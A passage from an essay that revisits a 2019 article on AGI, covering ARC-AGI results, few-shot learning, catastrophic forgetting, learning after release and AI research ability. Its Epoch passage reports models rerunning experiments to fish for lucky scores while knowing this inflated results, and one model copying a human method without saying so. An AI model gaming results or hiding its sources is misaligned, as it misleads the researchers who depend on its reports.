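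The puzzles Chollet published with the definition are now called ARC-AGI-1. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. Every puzzle is different, so memorised answers don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes later attempts to solve them. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest score was 53.5%, from programs that kept training during the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer, then showed that language models could solve puzzles of this kind.

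Version 2, released in March 2025, takes people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the next contest, whose results came out on 4 December, and that the best team scored 91.25%.

The foundation suspects that the leading companies' models made much of their progress on the first two versions through practice. Developers can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI, so the model's training data almost certainly included such puzzles.

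Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and has a few actions available, but gets no instructions or stated goal and must work out how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game, so trying everything blindly lowers the score. Humans could solve every game, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March.

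In July, OpenAI described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how it had raised its scores by changing the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. One setting let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the record of play when it grew too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's.

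On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November. That model also used an adapter from its developer. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

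### Missing flexibility, or the wrong interface and too little practice

Constantin's headline credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, and the 37-point gap between the two harnesses does show how much a score can depend on the set-up. But a harness that only preserves memory contains no knowledge of any game, so the model still has to discover the rules. Human players remember why they made their last move, so letting a model do the same makes the comparison fairer. The rise from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September, with the foundation's own harness, is also hard to attribute to OpenAI's software, although the foundation's harness let the model carry notes forward too.

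*DiG-bench* (2026) offers separate evidence that the early scores understated the models' reasoning. It recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games as closely as possible, using short strings of text instead of grids. People needed a median of 23 steps and Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 24. Five games are a small sample, and the copies were inexact because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial. Still, the result suggests that many of the models' difficulties in spring came from seeing the grid rather than working out unknown rules.

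The comparison with animals, though, should include perception. A bird that could reason about hidden food only after someone described the scene in text would starve. Models that do well with text and badly with spatial tasks have a gap in the abilities that the 2019 article was about, even if the gap isn't in reasoning.

The effect of practice is harder to judge than that of the interface. The foundation tried to make each game new. As a rough test, it treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate solutions. This should limit what a model gains from training on the public games, but it can't rule out training on a vast range of other games. If a score rises only after such training, the developers have closed the gap on one test without making the model a more efficient learner.

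Models that had improved rapidly on the grid puzzles scored almost nothing when the puzzles became games, while people could play straight away. This is therefore the best evidence that models lack flexibility. The best evidence against it is that scores then rose quickly, and much of the shortfall disappeared when models could remember their own reasoning. For abstract games, the evidence against now looks stronger, and the claim that current models cannot explore an unfamiliar game and infer its goal is no longer tenable.

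ARC-AGI-3 does not settle the question of physical common sense, because its games are turn-based and its designers deliberately excluded perception and quick reactions from the challenge. A fairer version of the 2024 experiment would give a current model frame-by-frame control of the simulated animal and let it practise only simple steering. It would also need new secret tests, because the original 900 are now public. If the model could steer to visible food but still failed to look behind the wall, the interface would no longer be a good explanation for the failure.

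## Learning from few examples, retaining skills and the role of computing power

Learning was one area where Shevlin and colleagues saw progress in 2019. Some image classifiers could learn a new category from a few pictures, and some networks could learn a second task without forgetting the first. Shevlin and colleagues still considered these advances narrow, and observed that researchers find it easier to raise scores on one problem, such as a particular data set, than to build a system with diverse skills.

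### Learning from a few examples

An ordinary image classifier may need thousands of labelled photographs of each kind of animal it learns to recognise. Few-shot learning means learning from only a handful of examples, and Shevlin and colleagues saw considerable promise in techniques such as meta-learning, or "learning to learn". In meta-learning, developers train a network on a long series of small tasks, each with only a few examples, and adjust it so that it learns new tasks more quickly.

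Within a year, language models gained the ability to learn from few examples in a different way. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), published in May 2020, presented OpenAI's GPT-3. The model had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, also called weights), ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text.

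To get a translation from GPT-3, a user could type "Translate English to French", then "sea otter => loutre de mer" and "peppermint => menthe poivrée", and finally "cheese =>". The model produces the most likely continuation, "fromage". Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights do not change, so what it learns about the task from the prompt is lost once the prompt is gone.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples helped, but most of the knowledge came from training. The same is true of the cheese prompt, because GPT-3's training data already contained plenty of French and the examples mainly showed what the user wanted. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how far the model learned new tasks from its prompt and how far it recognised tasks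 from its training. GPT-3 had also been trained on about 300 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), so only the last step of its learning relied on few examples.

The ability to learn from few examples is now routine. Users often give an instruction and no examples, and programmers put whole codebases into a prompt. The ARC-AGI-3 games are better evidence of learning, because players have to discover the rules for themselves. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

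In-context learning works less well when the examples have to convey taste. The research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 many samples of its house style and asked for a graphic. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the model put too much information in the graphic, whereas Epoch's own designer drew a clean, simple chart.

For tasks with a clear rule, models have largely closed the gap that the 2019 article described. Brown and colleagues called in-context learning a form of meta-learning, so Shevlin and colleagues were right to see promise in meta-learning, although it succeeded in text models rather than in image classifiers.

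### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network keeps all its skills in the same set of weights. If developers train it on task A and then only on task B, the second round changes whatever weights help with B, including those that A depends on. The network can abruptly lose the ability to do A, even if the two tasks are very similar. Shevlin and colleagues wrote that locking in the important weights could overcome this, and they recommended *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* by Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016).

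The method in that paper, elastic weight consolidation, does not quite lock the weights. It adds a penalty for moving them:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the network's error on task B. θ_i is the current value of a weight, and θ*_A,i is the value it had when training on A ended. F_i measures how strongly performance on A depends on that weight, and λ sets the importance of the old task relative to the new one. *EWGN* (2025) compares the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value and is stiffer for the weights that matter most to A.

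Suppose a network has only two weights, both equal to 1 after task A. The first matters a lot to A (F = 10) and the second hardly at all (F = 0.1). Task B requires the weights to add up to 4, and the error is the square of any shortfall. Ordinary training raises both weights to 2, which solves B but doubles the weight that matters most to A. With λ set to 2, the penalty for this change would be 10 × 1² + 0.1 × 1², or 10.1. Error plus penalty is lowest when the weights are about 1.02 and 2.80, where the penalty is 0.33. Almost all of the change is then in the second weight, which matters little to A. The weights add up to 3.82 instead of 4, so the network does slightly worse on B than after ordinary training.

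Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the method in a paper with the same title as the original and found the same trade-off. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels or rotating the images differently for each task. The penalty greatly reduced forgetting, but the networks learned new tasks slightly less efficiently.

Developers of LLMs mostly avoid the problem instead of solving it. They mix texts on law, cooking and programming, so the network keeps training on all of them. This is how one network can hold so many skills, but it doesn't help anyone add another skill later. Language models forget too, and larger ones forget more, according to research that *CLaaS* (2026) cites. One common remedy is rehearsal, which mixes material from old tasks, or imitations of it generated by the model, into the new training. Some researchers have also tried the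 2016 penalty on Gemma 2, a Google language model, in work listed in the references of *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026).

The 2019 article was therefore too optimistic about forgetting. The remedy it recommended reduces forgetting but also impairs new learning, and larger networks still need it.

### Learning after release

A new employee learns a company's customs over months. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it cannot learn a job this way, even if it retained its skills well during training.

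*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tries to measure how far AI models fall short of that. It follows a standard psychological theory in dividing human abilities into ten areas, each worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57.

Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The tests for this include recalling the main conflict in a film the user showed the model the previous weekend, and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored four out of ten for retrieving stored knowledge, with all four points for producing ideas and words fluently and none for avoiding hallucinations.

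Hendrycks and colleagues call the first problem "amnesia". Users work around it by putting documents and past conversations into the prompt, or by letting the model search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues object that long prompts are expensive, can overload the model's attention and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its score of zero depends on what counts as memory. A model that kept notes and reread them before each conversation could answer the question about the film. Shevlin and colleagues describe pen and paper as extending human memory, so it would be odd to disregard a machine's notes altogether. But notes preserve facts better than skills. A pianist improves because practice changes her, and reading a diary of her lessons would not have the same effect.

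The total score also makes the gap look small. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent, when equal weighting deducts only ten points in a hundred for this. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses averages that one very low score can sharply reduce. GPT-5's four scores for working memory have an ordinary average of 43.8 but a geometric mean of 1.9, because it scored zero on sound. That seems too harsh, since a deaf person with full marks on everything else would also score close to zero. Reynolds's point is stronger because it concerns one ability that many others depend on.

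In 2026, researchers were still working on how models could learn after release. *CLaaS* proposes updating a model from the feedback it receives in use, while rehearsing earlier experiences to limit forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a more practical obstacle, which is that changing a released model's weights invalidates its benchmark reports, safety reviews and any outside approval, because these all apply to one exact set of weights. It argues that this is a greater drawback than the computing required, and proposes a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same. Of the eight steps in its argument, one is proved, six rest on measurements and the last is still open.

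So even a full technical solution to forgetting might not lead companies to release models that learn continuously. Of the weaknesses in learning that the 2019 article named, forgetting has changed least.

### Correcting errors and finding new methods

Shevlin and colleagues also treated error correction as a measure of intelligence, and innovative behaviour as one of the things animals have and machines lack. Language models correct many of their mistakes when an external signal, such as a program crash, reveals them, but noticing an error without such a signal is harder. Engineers increasingly rely on AI to write tests and check code, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 455*.

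Epoch AI tested this indirectly in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each got one attempt per task and no human help. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

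Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and fell short on tasks that required broader judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting results. A system that misjudges its own results will often miss what needs correcting. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the two models in the title, which led Epoch's index of benchmark results.

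AI agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of freelance projects they complete as well as a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the index began.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test of innovation, in which Epoch asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. Epoch compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

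On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also slowed training considerably, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and the records show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints". This failing differs from GPT-6 Astra's misreading of an experiment because these models were aware of the problem.

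Two newer models had probably read about the human method in training, but they did not match it either. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partially copying the method, though it did not acknowledge the copying. Fable 5.1 tried to build the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both bottlenecks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* places more emphasis on the open-ended part of the work. In its two case studies, agents completed all of the engineering unaided, but expert graders rejected the results.

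Epoch's test puts the models at a disadvantage because its designers chose a human method already known to succeed. Nobody gave a group of human researchers the same question and the same 3,000 hours, and many of them would presumably have failed too. The result is good evidence that these models could not yet replace a successful inventor of training methods, but it provides little evidence about everyday inventiveness, such as a crow's use of a stick as a tool.

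AI has also beaten human experts at improving a program whose speed a computer can measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites TTT-Discover, which keeps training a model while the model works on a problem. In January 2026, TTT-Discover improved on the best human version of a small GPU program from the protein-folding system AlphaFold by more than 15%. The experts who had set the task judged its strategy similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better", which makes the result a skilled refinement rather than a new approach.

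### Adjustments or new ideas

Shevlin and colleagues left open whether AGI would require "major new conceptual leaps" or only improved methods and more computing power. Their case for the second possibility rests on Hume and Thorndike's view that association underlies thought and animal behaviour. They described reinforcement learning as "AI's version of associative learning", since an agent that receives a reward after an action becomes more likely to repeat it.

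The premise is controversial, and the article itself lists causal reasoning as a separate and rarer ability. Hume would have replied that belief in causes is a habit people form by seeing one event regularly follow another. Even if he was right, the argument shows only that association is enough in a brain, with whatever structure evolution has built into it. A large network may lack that structure.

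LLMs were first trained to predict text, a task that involves no rewards for actions. The network predicts the next word, compares its prediction with the actual word and adjusts its weights. This is closer to Hume's association of ideas, in which one thought brings to mind others that usually accompany it, than to the learning of Thorndike's animals, which repeated whatever had brought them food. Reinforcement learning came later, notably on mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers also trained models to reason at length before answering and connected them to tools such as search engines.

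All of this progress can be seen as an adjustment of methods that existed when the article appeared. OpenAI had released GPT-2, a smaller text predictor than GPT-3, seven months earlier, and Brown and colleagues attributed GPT-3's gains in few-shot learning to its size. AlphaGo had already learned from a reward that a computer could check, and it examined many continuations before choosing a move.

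Progress since then has also been cumulative. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the longest tasks that models complete half the time. According to figures cited by Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, this length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026.

In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) extends the argument to robots. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0, where the previous best was 20%, and he writes that robotics is "quickly falling to the bitter lesson". The term "bitter lesson" comes from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods using growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

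However, computing power alone does not explain the progress. More of it would have made AlphaGo's methods produce a stronger Go program, but no amount would have produced a translator. Someone had to discover that a text predictor could take on a new task from a sentence of instructions, which Shevlin and colleagues did not anticipate in 2019. Reasoning at length also let models solve grid puzzles that larger networks had failed to solve. Shevlin and colleagues had expected researchers to combine many separate advances, but LLMs gained a wide range of abilities from one training method, which looks more like a discovery than an improvement to a known technique.

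The article gives no criterion for a conceptual leap, so both descriptions are defensible. One reasonable test is whether a capable research team in 2019, given the computers of 2026 but none of the papers in between, would have built something like today's models within a few years by extending what it knew. The team probably would have developed text prediction and tool use, because early versions of both existed. Long reasoning trained by reinforcement learning is less certain, though AlphaGo was a precedent. On this test, the case for adjustment is stronger for what AI has achieved so far.

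Learning after release could still change that answer. Rehearsal extends existing methods, as do small add-on sets of weights, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest as a possible form of long-term memory. If these let a model build up skill over months of work, adjusting existing methods will have been enough to close the largest remaining gap in learning as well. If larger models keep forgetting more, researchers may need a different way of storing what a network learns. Shevlin and colleagues expected ideas from neuroscience to become critical then. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues modelled on the way brains protect important synapses, was an early attempt at such a method.
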